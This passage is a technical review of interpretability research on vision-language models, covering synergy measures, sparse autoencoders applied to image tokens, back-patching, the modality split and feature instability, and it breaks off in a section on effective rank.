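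*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the original measure does not fully capture redundancy. Suppose V and L are independent bits and the answer is the pair (V, L). Intuitively, each source contributes one bit of its own, but both minimum rules give one bit of redundancy and one of synergy.

Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a definition in 2014 that gives the intuitive result. It uses the joint distribution in which the two sources together provide the least information about the answer, out of all those that preserve each source's own relationship with the answer. Synergy is the amount of information the two sources provide in the real distribution beyond that minimum.

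Compression also matters. PCA keeps the directions that vary most, whether or not they are relevant to the answer, so it could discard a weak signal that decides between "left" and "right". Before PCA, averaging all the image positions blurs which attribute belongs to which object, and this kind of binding is the paper's own example of synergy. The general pattern held with other pooling methods and with 16 to 64 retained dimensions, so the exact settings are unlikely to be the cause, but every version still compressed each modality into one short vector.

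Even a carefully built estimator can underestimate synergy. Zhao and colleagues tested theirs on artificial data with discrete targets and known true values. When the data contained only synergy, with a true value of 0.56, the estimator put synergy at 0.30 and redundancy at 0.12.

### Taking the inputs as sources

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, found nearly the opposite for one of the same models. They defined V and L as the input image and text embeddings, and Y as the model's choice from a fixed set of options. They ran the model three times per question: once normally, once with random noise in place of the text, and once with noise in place of the image. They then applied the Bertschinger definition.

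In LLaVA-1.5-7B, synergy was negligible while only the adapter was being trained. It grew once the language model was trained too, and was the largest component by the end of training. In the 13-billion-parameter version, however, language-unique information became the largest component. The logit lens, applied to each layer, showed that language-unique information dropped and synergy jumped at the final layer.

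The benchmarks differ from GQA, so this is not a direct replication, but the choice of sources could explain much of the conflict. If the sources are fixed at the input, the XOR answer counts as synergy wherever in the network the model computes it, but if they change from layer to layer, it stops counting once attention copies the image bit. The estimator is a less likely explanation, because the one Xiu and colleagues use found even less of the true synergy in Zhao and colleagues' test, 0.15 out of 0.56. Zhao and colleagues also found high synergy when they applied their own flow-based method to visual question answering with the image and the question as sources.

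Xiu and colleagues have some outside evidence for their synergy measure. Across 26 models, those with more synergy lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image. The rank correlations were 0.81 and 0.74 on two general benchmarks, and 0.46 and 0.40 on two that depend more on language-side knowledge. They note that PID is correlational and that noise removes a modality only approximately. Their synergy shows that the answer depends on both inputs together, which is compatible with the answer being readable from the question positions alone by the last layers. Neither decomposition identifies the computation that combined the inputs.

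Later work uses both approaches. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) follows Xiu and colleagues in decomposing the final decision. *GeoPID* (2026) looks inside the model for shared, vision-unique and text-unique directions, then amplifies the vision-unique ones and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. One of its examples pairs a photograph of a messy room with a caption praising the room's tidiness. A model that ignored the photograph would take the praise as sincere.

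## Reading image tokens with a language model's sparse autoencoders

Information measures estimate how much an image's representation reveals about the answer, but they don't identify what the representation contains. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can help, because researchers can describe each feature by the inputs that activate it. Some vision-language models are built on text-only language models that already have public SAEs, so researchers can apply those SAEs to the image tokens. If a patch showing a dolphin activates a feature that also responds to text about sea animals, the image and text representations share a direction.

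### A frozen language model and a trained adapter

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, 2025) built a model for this test by connecting a CLIP encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, through one linear layer. They trained only that layer, the adapter, first on about 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. Each picture becomes 256 image tokens.

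Multimodal training normally changes the language model, so an SAE trained beforehand might fit the image tokens badly for that reason alone. Freezing the language model rules this out and forces the adapter to express the image in directions the model can already use. One mismatch remains, because the SAEs, from the public Gemma Scope collection, were trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2b, not the chat version.

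The frozen model is usable but weak. It answers 39.6% of GQA questions correctly, against 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

A standard SAE learns by minimising

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

where x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. (Gemma Scope's SAEs penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength.) Each SAE is trained on text activations from a single layer, so it has no reason to learn a direction that text never uses at that layer.

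Venhoff and colleagues took three measurements at every layer. The first was the average reconstruction error over the N image tokens:

E(l) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖vᵢ(l) − SAEₗ(vᵢ(l))‖²

where vᵢ(l) is the state of image token i after layer l. The second was the fraction of the SAE's features that were active. For the third, they discarded features that fire on many inputs, took the three strongest of the rest across the whole picture, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the image. As a baseline, they ran text-only versions of the same examples, with the relevant information written out.

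All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. By that layer, the error and the number of active features had fallen, and the rate of matching descriptions had risen steeply. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image representations gradually become language representations, and that the encoder's output is fundamentally misaligned with the early layers.

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues saw a similar progression in a work-in-progress post on a LLaVA model built on an earlier Gemma. Across 100 pictures of dolphins, the most common layer-0 feature, which concerned cooking recipes and server deployment, appeared in 30. At layer 10, a feature for underwater animals and marine research appeared in 88. Some matches were not visual. At layer 12, 89 of 100 pictures of clouds activated a feature described as cloud computing and infrastructure.

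### What a poor fit at an early layer can mean

A high reconstruction error has at least two possible explanations. The image token may contain nothing that resembles language, or it may resemble the text representations of a different layer.

Suppose that text about dogs sits at (1,0,0) in layer 1, where the model mostly represents the word itself, and at (0,1,0) in layer 18, where it represents the meaning. An image token that enters the model at (0,1,0) already matches the layer-18 representation of the text. The layer-1 SAE was trained only on activations along the first coordinate, so it reconstructs this token as (0,0,0), with an error of 1. It gives the same error for an image token at (0,0,1), a direction text never uses. The layer-18 SAE could reconstruct the first token but not the second. Venhoff and colleagues applied each SAE only to activations from its own layer, so their error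 curve can't distinguish the two cases.

The squared error also grows with the length of the vectors. If an SAE's reconstruction is off by a tenth of the vector's length, the squared error is 1 for a vector of length 10 and 100 for a vector of length 100. Dividing by the variance of the activations would correct for this.

Features can also carry information about an object in layers where their descriptions don't yet make sense. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the SAE features to recognise 100 kinds of object. It worked best with features from layer 10, but it also did moderately well with layer 6 when it could use many features. The most common layer-6 feature for dolphins was described as concerning a book title.

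### Image tokens that resemble later text

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran about 3 million short image descriptions through a language model and stored the words' states at eight layers. They then compared each image token with the stored states from all eight layers and found those with the highest cosine similarity. The closest match for a patch of a clock tower might be the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

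Their main experiments also used frozen encoders and frozen language models, in nine combinations, with a small MLP as the adapter. In one combination, most of the closest matches for image tokens at the input came from layer 8. In another, the closest matches came from layer 16 regardless of the image token's layer. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in six existing vision-language models.

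Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens change very little from layer to layer. The late convergence in the frozen Gemma model may therefore be largely due to text representations moving towards a form that the image tokens had from the start. Some of the movement comes from the image tokens, since their similarity to their closest matches usually increases with depth. The study did not include Gemma-2-2b, but applying that model's layer-18 SAE to image tokens from layer 0 would test this explanation directly.

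An image token counted as readable if GPT-5 judged that any of its top five words related to the image. On average across 15 models, 68% of image tokens were readable, compared with 24% using the logit lens and 32% when the tokens were compared with the model's input word embeddings.

These percentages probably overstate the difference. A word counts as a match even if it describes something elsewhere in the picture or is only conceptually related. The stored words also come from descriptions of photographs, so even one picked at random, such as "tree" or "man", has a fair chance of fitting. The other two methods draw on the whole vocabulary, including fragments of words. This problem affects the finding about layers less, because every layer's matches come from the same descriptions.

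The method did worse on two larger models, one of them LLaVA-NeXT-34B, with only 33–35% of tokens passing. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) decodes LLaVA-NeXT-34B's image tokens through a set of attention heads and reports scores 40.5 points higher on average across layers. Much of that model's apparent lack of content was therefore a limitation of the first method.

Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the content they found affects the model's behaviour. The OCR-heads study tested this for its own readings in Qwen3-VL models. Editing the part of the activation that the heads read could make a model describe an ant in a picture as an iPod.

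### Moving late image activations to earlier layers

Even if image tokens resemble language from the start, their content may become useful too late. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, using five tasks that each had a version with the data as text and a version with the data as an image. The models usually did better on the text. Qwen2-VL solved 99.2% of written sums but only 67.6% of similar sums shown as images.

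For each version, the researchers looked for a circuit, defined as the smallest set of attention heads and MLP neurons that accounts for over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer. The text and image circuits shared few components, but the researchers could swap the parts that process the question or produce the answer with little loss in performance. When they swapped the parts that process the data, performance was no better than with random components. The difference therefore lies mainly in how the model processes the picture.

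Nikankin and colleagues also found that image tokens grow more similar to the matching text with depth, mostly after the model has already passed their information on to later positions. They compared image and text only within the same layer, so this measurement has the same ambiguity as the SAE error. Their intervention, back-patching, adds independent evidence. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model on the image and question, and record the image tokens' activations at a later layer.
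2. Run it again, and replace the image tokens' activations at an earlier layer with the recorded ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run normally, so that the text tokens can read the more developed image representations sooner.

Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text. Without one result, a 17.8-point rise for Pixtral on judging the mood of a scene, the average would be about 3.7 points. The researchers also chose the best combination of layers for each model and task, which tends to inflate the gains. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, the best settings added 3.2 to 4.6 points.

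Back-patching also gives the image tokens extra computation, which might help by itself. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text versions and found smaller gains than with images in about 79% of cases. But text accuracy was already close to 100% on several tasks, which left little room for improvement. Repeating the patch added more computation but usually lowered accuracy.

The results support the idea that useful image content emerges in later layers. They are weaker evidence that this happens because image tokens in earlier layers don't yet resemble language. A layer-20 activation placed at layer 5 may not resemble layer-5 text, and it may help just because more layers have processed the image.

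### Recognising something too late to recall facts about it

To answer a factual question about a picture, such as which country a glacier is in, a model must recognise the glacier and then retrieve facts about it. In text-only models, early MLPs at the token positions of a name retrieve many of these facts. If a vision-language model recognises the glacier only in later layers, that is too late for those early MLPs to retrieve the facts.

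Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested this explanation. They asked 14 vision-language models questions about a subject twice, once showing it in a picture and once naming it in the text, and counted only pictures whose subject the model could identify. Eleven models did worse with pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 30% with names to 19% with pictures, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's fell from 44% to 28%. Gemma-3-12B scored 40% either way, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score rose from 49% to 53%.

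Next, they added noise to the name or the image tokens and used gradients to estimate which layers mattered for the answer. With a written name, the models relied on early layers at the name's positions and on middle-to-late layers at the last position. When the subject was in a picture, three LLaVA-style models relied only on the middle-to-late layers, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both groups.

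The main intervention took the early MLP outputs that the original language model produced for the written name and inserted them into the LLaVA-style models. It used questions that the language model had answered correctly and the vision-language model had not.

| Intervention | Share of failed questions recovered |
|---|---|
| Language model's MLP outputs, at a selected position | 35% |
| Language model's MLP outputs, at a random position | 16% |
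| Back-patching | 13% |

The 35% shows that later layers can use these MLP outputs when they are present. But the inserted vectors come from a run in which the name was written out, so they may already contain the answer. The researchers also chose the position by estimating where the patch would push the model most towards the language model's answer, which was correct in these cases. This gives the method an advantage over random placement. Back-patching did no better than inserting the MLP outputs at random. In Nikankin and colleagues' experiments, it also added only 0.3 to 2.4 points on factual questions.

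*Too Late to Recall* also trained probes to identify the pictured object from the question tokens. Their accuracy stayed low until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA-style models but was high throughout in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Low accuracy in early layers shows that the object's identity has not yet reached the question tokens, but it may already be present at the image positions, which these probes did not read.

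Asking the models to reason in writing before they answer is a further check, because the model can then write the subject's name and read it back as text. This raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's score from 28% to 37% and Pixtral-12B's from 36% to 48%, larger gains than their language models made on the text versions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell by one percentage point, which the researchers attribute to less structured answers.

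These findings are compatible with the Mid-Layer Leap. An image token may resemble the word "glacier" at the input, but the model may need many more layers to identify which glacier it is. The delay isn't inherent to vision-language models, since Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B show little sign of it on factual questions. Gemma 3 was trained on images and text together, and Qwen2.5-VL had far more multimodal training than the LLaVA models, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of either difference.

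### Adapting the SAEs to multimodal activations

In most vision-language models, the language model isn't frozen during multimodal training, so researchers may need to update its SAEs. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) took public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and trained them further on activations from LLaVA-MORE, which uses that language model. The activations came from 50,000 image-question pairs. The table gives the average fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, so 0 means perfect reconstruction.

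| Tokens used in training | Starting point | Mean FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Language model's SAE | 0.005 |
| Image and text | Language model's SAE | 0.032 |
| Image only | Language model's SAE | 0.037 |
| Image and text | Random weights | 0.050 |

Training on image tokens also turned many features away from their original directions in the early layers, but much less in later ones. This agrees with the poor early-layer fit in the frozen Gemma model, as measured by FVU, which corrects for vector length. Text may fit better partly because the questions are short and often similar.

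*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar et al., 2026) extends the method to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model to find what training changed. The paper compares each feature's direction in the original SAE with its direction in the adapted one, using cosine similarity.

They train only on text tokens, because a language model acquires multimodal abilities when its text tokens attend to the image. The text activations reflect the effect of the image but stay close to the original language features, which keeps the two SAEs comparable. Training on image tokens would shift the features towards the adapter's output. However, the method detects image information only after attention has carried it to the text.

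To find features for spatial relations, Batra and colleagues keep those that meet four conditions:

- The feature's direction is among the 25% that changed most.
- It is active when the model answers questions about images.
- It fires more often on questions about spatial relations than on general ones.
- It still fires when a neutral prompt replaces the spatial question.

The second condition is weaker than it sounds because the SAE reads text tokens, so the question alone could activate a feature. A control for this kept the text fixed and changed the image, which lowered the features' average activation.

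They then tested individual features by removing their directions from the text activations:

y ← y − (yᵀv)v

where v is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. If y is (3,2) and v is (1,0), the result is (0,2). For the top features, accuracy on spatial questions fell by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5-2B, while accuracy on general questions changed by at most 1.5 points. Each feature's spatial test used the examples that activated it most, so the drops show what it does where it is strongest and would probably be smaller on a random set of spatial questions.

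The comparison between the two SAEs seems to matter. In PaliGemma 2, the researchers repeated the test with features they chose using fewer criteria.

| How they chose the features | Change on spatial questions | Change on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Same, and still active with neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
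| All four conditions | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Without the comparison, the method mostly finds directions that the model needs for everything. Batra and colleagues also trained an SAE on LLaVA-MORE from scratch, and removing its top ten spatial features had almost no effect. They conclude that ordinary SAE training does not recover the causally effective features. But all ten fired on every spatial example and came from one early layer, so the selection rule may have missed better features in the SAE.

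In PaliGemma 2, removing the same directions had about three times as much effect after instruction tuning as before. Removing a feature for "right side of" caused a 2.1-point drop before tuning and a 30.6-point drop after. The researchers take this as evidence that the model acquired these abilities during multimodal training, though the earlier version might also represent the same relations along slightly different directions.

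Both studies trace spatial features back to attention heads by replacing the image tokens with an average image embedding and using gradients to estimate which heads contributed most to each feature. A few heads in the middle layers had the largest estimated contributions, and one in layer 13 of LLaVA-MORE recurred across several questions about objects on top of others. The gradients only approximate the effect of replacing each head's output and measuring the result.

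Multimodal SAEs can also guide training. SAE-V, for example, uses features that respond to both images and text to select training data.

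## What sparse autoencoders miss about cross-modal exchange

The SAEs in the frozen Gemma experiment were trained only on text, so every feature they found at an image token was one that text also uses. An SAE trained on both images and text may instead learn one feature for dogs in pictures and another for dogs in sentences, a tendency researchers call the modality split. Someone searching such an SAE for a concept that passes from image to text could find no shared feature, even if the model itself represents both in the same way.

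### Why sparsity favours separate features

Suppose a concept appears as c + g in images and as c − g in text, where c is the common part and g is the part that changes sign. If c = (4,0) and g = (0,3), the image vector is (4,3) and the text vector is (4,−3), and both have length 5.

An SAE can reconstruct both vectors exactly in two ways. It can learn one feature along (4,3) and another along (4,−3), so that each input activates a single feature with strength 5. Or it can learn a shared feature for c and separate features for g and −g, which are both needed because strengths cannot be negative. Each input then activates two features with a total strength of 4 + 3 = 7. A sparsity penalty on either the number of active features or their total strength therefore favours the first solution, which has a separate feature for each input.

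The number of features the split saves depends on g. If every concept has its own g, a picture with 20 concepts needs 20 split features or 40 shared ones. If g is one constant offset for all pictures, a single extra feature covers it, so the picture needs 20 split features or 21 shared ones.

*Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon et al., 2026) proves a version of this argument. When a concept's image and text directions differ and the SAE has at least twice as many features as there are concepts, giving each direction its own feature minimizes the reconstruction loss in the limit of very sparse concepts. With fewer features, the SAE must merge some directions, and it tends to merge those closest in angle, whether or not they represent the same concept.

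### The split in CLIP and SigLIP

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, measured the split in CLIP, two versions of a similar encoder called SigLIP, and a fourth model, AIMv2. They trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings of pictures and captions and gave each feature a modality score:

score = E(image) / (E(image) + E(text))

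where E is the feature's average strength on inputs of that kind. A feature with a score of 1 fires only for images, and one with a score of 0 fires only for text. In all four models the scores clustered at the two extremes. When the researchers weighted features by their average strength, almost everything came from features that serve one modality. Changing the training mix from five images per text to five texts per image altered how many features of each kind the SAE learned, but the strongest features stayed much the same.

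A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature can fire only for images even if its direction barely separates images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by using each feature's direction to classify inputs by modality. Many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. The researchers attribute this to the SAE's cut-off, which keeps only the highest-scoring features for each input. For example, with a cut-off of 0.50, a feature that scores 0.52 on pictures of surfboards and 0.48 on captions about them fires only for the pictures. The modality scores therefore exaggerate how differently the model represents images and text.

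To look for differences in direction more directly, Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then found pairs of features that tend to fire on matching pictures and captions. In CLIP, the image and text features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but their cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was 0.42. Even pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more usually remained some distance apart in all four encoders they tested. Part of that distance may come from SAE training, since two SAEs trained on identical data also learn somewhat different directions.

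### Does a decoder have the same split?

These findings do not automatically apply to a decoder's residual stream. CLIP and SigLIP convert a whole picture or caption into one vector, and their training compares only image vectors with caption vectors. In a decoder, a text position may already contain image content.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used other models to summarise what activates each feature. With a standard SAE, 66–77% of the features these models could describe had both an image meaning and a text meaning, depending on the layer, but the two meanings agreed for only 29–33% of those features. One feature from their modified SAE responded to both pictures of pugs and the word "umpire".

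The problem in this decoder is therefore partly the reverse of the one in CLIP, because a single feature can cover unrelated things in the two modalities. The method may overstate how common this is, since it summarises a feature's strongest examples in each modality even if the feature fires much more weakly in one modality than in the other.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result for LLaVA's middle layers, where similar features fired when the model defined a clock and when it described a photograph of one. However, the features for the photograph came from the model's written response, so the comparison is between two pieces of text and provides little evidence about the image tokens. The paper calls the result qualitative.

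### Four ways to reduce the split

All four remedies date from 2026. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, train on matching pairs and add a penalty to the reconstruction error:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

Here x and y are the image and text embeddings, and zᵢ and wᵢ are the strengths of feature i on each. The penalty is 5 + 5 = 10 if the image and caption each activate a different feature with strength 5, but √50, or about 7.1, if they both activate the same feature with that strength. During training, the method also hides the same random subset of features from both inputs, so both must be encoded using the remaining features.

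Kaushik and colleagues tested this with zero-shot classification, which assigns a picture to the class whose name has the most similar features. In a completely split SAE, this similarity would always be zero. On CLIP embeddings, accuracy for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) rose from 0.657 with a standard SAE to 0.842, and accuracy for ImageNet rose from 0.303 to 0.373. The original embeddings scored 0.916 and 0.686, so much of the alignment was still missing on ImageNet, the harder task.

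Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from what they call the Iso-Energy Assumption: a truly shared concept should have the same average squared strength in images and in text. Their aligned SAE minimises

L = L(SAE) − β × (average cosine similarity between the features of matching inputs)

with a weight β of about 0.0001. The penalty demands more than the assumption does, since two unrelated features could have equal energy but would not fire on the same pairs.

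The aligned SAE builds on matching pursuit, which chooses one feature at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which introduced this kind of SAE, reports that the early steps capture modality-specific content and the later steps capture shared concepts.

In artificial data whose shared concepts had the same direction in both modalities, the penalty raised the SAE's accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52 in recovering when each concept was active. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the penalty, so the penalty did not create false shared features.

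On six real encoders, Dhimoïla and colleagues compared how much of the image-text alignment came from shared features with how much came from single-modality ones. The ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.23 in the smaller CLIP model and from 0.71 to 1.48 in SigLIP2. Only the smaller CLIP model's ratio rose more than tenfold, and the other five rose by factors of 1.6 to 3.9, although the paper describes the increase as more than tenfold across models. Explained variance fell by at most 0.022, partly because they chose β to keep the drop below 0.05.

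Lee and colleagues train a separate SAE for each modality and then renumber the text features without changing either set of directions. An algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total correlation across matching inputs. They compare this approach with the other two on CLIP, using SAEs with the same total number of parameters. Retrieval below is the percentage of cases in which the correct caption or picture ranked first.

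| Method | Reconstruction error | Image-to-text retrieval | Text-to-image retrieval | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| Shared, with Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| Shared, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs, before matching | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate SAEs, after matching | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

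Matching afterwards was clearly best for retrieval, while the group-sparse penalty was slightly ahead on ImageNet. The Iso-Energy result is less informative because its image-to-text score had a spread of 1.9 points across runs, more than its gap to the plain shared SAE. Lee and colleagues also used SAEs that keep the k strongest features, so they tested the penalty without matching pursuit.

The structured SAE of Liao and colleagues, the only one of the four tested in a decoder, addresses a different fault. A feature for a park bench may also fire on patches of grass. They group each picture's patches into regions by attention and distance, and add two penalties:

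exclusive = (1/N) Σⱼ (Σᵣ sᵣⱼ)²

group = (1/G) Σᵣ Σⱼ sᵣⱼ

where sᵣⱼ is the combined strength of feature j over the patches of region r, N is the number of features and G the number of regions. Leaving out the 1/N, one feature that fires with strength 1 in three regions has an exclusive penalty of 3² = 9, while three features that each fire in one region have a total of 3. The group penalty encourages patches in the same region to use the same few features.

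At layer 15, the average overlap between features and regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594, with explained variance still above 0.99. The overlap score uses the same kind of regions as the training penalties, so some improvement was to be expected. Among features with both an image and a text meaning, the share whose meanings agreed rose at every layer, by 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points. But far fewer features had both meanings. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all describable features that represent the same concept in both modalities:

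| Layer | Both meanings, standard SAE | Same concept, standard SAE | Both meanings, structured SAE | Same concept, structured SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% | 22.7% | 72.1% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 25.2% | 48.2% | 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% | 21.9% | 40.4% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 20.2% | 54.9% | 17.5% |

At three of the four layers, the structured SAE has a smaller share of truly cross-modal features than the standard one. It makes features cleaner mainly by making more of them purely visual.

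### Artefact or fact about the model?

Kaushik and colleagues see the split largely as a bias of SAE training. They prove that if a split set of features can represent a collection of matching pairs, a less split set can too, with one more active feature per input, as in the example with c and g. However, the new set needs an extra feature for every pair in the data, so the theorem shows that features can be shared, but not that the shared features would be meaningful concepts.

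Lee and colleagues attribute the split to real differences in direction, which they think a good decomposition should preserve. They prove that a strong enough alignment penalty merges the two directions into one, which loses information. In the example, the merged feature would point along c and reconstruct both vectors as (4,0), losing 9/25, or 36%, of their squared length. But the proof covers only SAEs with one active feature per input. An SAE that could also use a feature for g would keep both the alignment and the accuracy, and the only drawback would be less sparse activations.

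Dhimoïla and colleagues take an intermediate position, holding that shared features carry the alignment and that single-modality features are real but mostly act as constant biases. Papadimitriou and colleagues had instead proposed that pairs of single-modality features carry the alignment, such as a visual feature for surfboards paired with a cluster of text features that have similar directions.

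Both sets of features in the example rebuild the data perfectly, so reconstruction cannot settle the dispute. It is more useful to ask which directions the rest of the model relies on. In CLIP the only later step is to compare the image vector with the text vector, which here gives a score of 4 × 4 + 3 × (−3) = 7. If g is the same for every concept, it lowers every score by 9 and doesn't change which caption scores highest, but if each concept has its own g, removing it could change the ranking.

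Dhimoïla and colleagues removed the single-modality features and measured how much retrieval performance fell. With the aligned SAE, it fell by 0.125 for the smaller CLIP model and by at most 0.021 for the other five encoders. This suggests that g is mostly constant in those five. The distances that Lee and colleagues found do not contradict this, since a constant offset would also separate matching features. In a decoder, any later layer could use g, so the equivalent test would be to remove g from the image tokens and see whether the answer changes.

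### Features that change between training runs

The pair c and g spans the same plane as the pair c + g and c − g. An SAE may learn either pair or other axes in that plane, and the axes may differ each time it is trained.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a text-only model, changing only the random starting values. On average, a feature had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. Masking the unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than masking the stable ones. Together, the unstable features spanned much the same subspace in every run, which is consistent with each run learning different axes for that subspace.

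Other studies report less agreement, though they measure it differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features recurred across runs in a large SAE trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B. For SigLIP2, Papadimitriou and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.16 across all 4,096 features but 0.92 for the strongest 512, which account for about 99% of total activation.

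The unstable features are mostly rare, but they can still be meaningful. Those in the SigLIP2 study included features for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, the kind of specific content a researcher might want to follow from a picture into an answer.

*Aligned Training* (2026) reports a training method that improves stability for Gemma 2 2B, and attributes the apparent stability of an earlier method to runs that began from the same starting point. The model diffing of Batra and colleagues calls for similar caution. Their adapted SAE starts from the original one, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence that the features are the right ones.

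### One state, four histories

Even a perfectly stable SAE with no modality split would have a deeper limitation if it read the residual stream, because different writes can add up to the same state. The final state (1,1,1) of the opening example, with its dog, question and answer signals, could have come about in at least four ways:

| History | Start | Attention adds | MLP adds | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
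| The image shows a dog | (0,1,0) | (1,0,0), from the image | (0,0,1) | (1,1,1) |
| The token itself says "dog" | (1,1,0) | (0,0,0) | (0,0,1) | (1,1,1) |
| An earlier text token says "dog" | (0,1,0) | (1,0,0), from that token | (0,0,1) | (1,1,1) |
| Another position has already found the answer, and the model lacks the MLP unit | (0,1,0) | (1,0,1), from that position | (0,0,0) | (1,1,1) |

An SAE computes its features only from the state, so it returns the same features with the same strengths in all four rows. Only the first row involves an exchange between image and text. We cannot tell from an active "dog" feature which layer wrote the dog signal, which token it came from or what computation produced it. An SAE also cannot detect anything that a later layer has erased from the state. If one layer adds (1,0,0) and the next adds (−1,0,0), the two cancel, and an SAE applied after both layers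 detects neither.

Real models may contain more evidence of where content came from. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and a head that copies c from an image token might also copy some of g. A feature for c + g at a text position would then suggest that the content came from the image, and a remedy that removed the modality split would discard this evidence. But such traces may not exist, and an SAE may not keep them if they do.

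### What can be recovered in other ways

The limitation comes from the choice of what to decompose, so one response is to train SAEs on attention and MLP updates. This identifies the layer and component that produced each signal. But an attention update is a sum over source positions, so the first and third rows still look identical, and an MLP update still does not show what triggered it.

Researchers can also compare features at successive layers. Gerasimov and colleagues describe several methods for this, including one that builds graphs of features across layers. If a dog feature is present after layer 10 and has no counterpart after layer 9, layer 10 probably wrote it. This comparison can indicate which layer wrote a feature without training anything on updates, but it doesn't identify the source token, and it can't distinguish attention from the MLP without another SAE between them.

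SAE instability makes it harder to interpret a feature that has no counterpart in the previous layer. A feature that seems new at layer 10 may have existed at layer 9 along directions that the layer-9 SAE happened not to learn.

Ablation, as in the experiments on spatial features, shows whether later layers use a feature, but not where the feature came from. Deleting the dog feature would have the same effect in all four rows, since everything after the state is the same.

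To find the feature's origin, a researcher has to intervene earlier in the model and watch how the feature changes. Blocking attention from the text position to the image would remove the dog feature in the first row but not in the second or third, provided the shift in attention weights does not interfere. Changing the question would then show whether what the MLP writes depends on the question. In the small example, a few such tests would recover the feature's whole history. A real model has thousands of features and hundreds of attention heads, so researchers cannot test every combination and must first guess which ones matter.

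## Measuring what attention and MLP layers add to the stream

The updates a(l) and f(l) can differ between some histories that have the same SAE features, and anyone who can run a model can record these updates without training any features. They are hard to summarise because a single question about a picture produces two updates at every position in every layer, each with thousands of coordinates.

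Two studies summarize the updates from attention and MLP layers with a few numbers per layer. *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (Xi, Tian and colleagues, 2026, ICML) measures whether the updates point in new directions. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) measures how large the updates are and concludes that models integrate the image only in their last layers.

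### Effective rank, RID and MixIG

Xi and colleagues stack the states of all tokens at a layer into a matrix X, with one row for each of the S tokens (image and text together) and one column for each of the H dimensions. A singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σᵢ that measures how much of the data lies along it. If pᵢ is each singular value's share of their sum, the effective rank is

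eRank(X) = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

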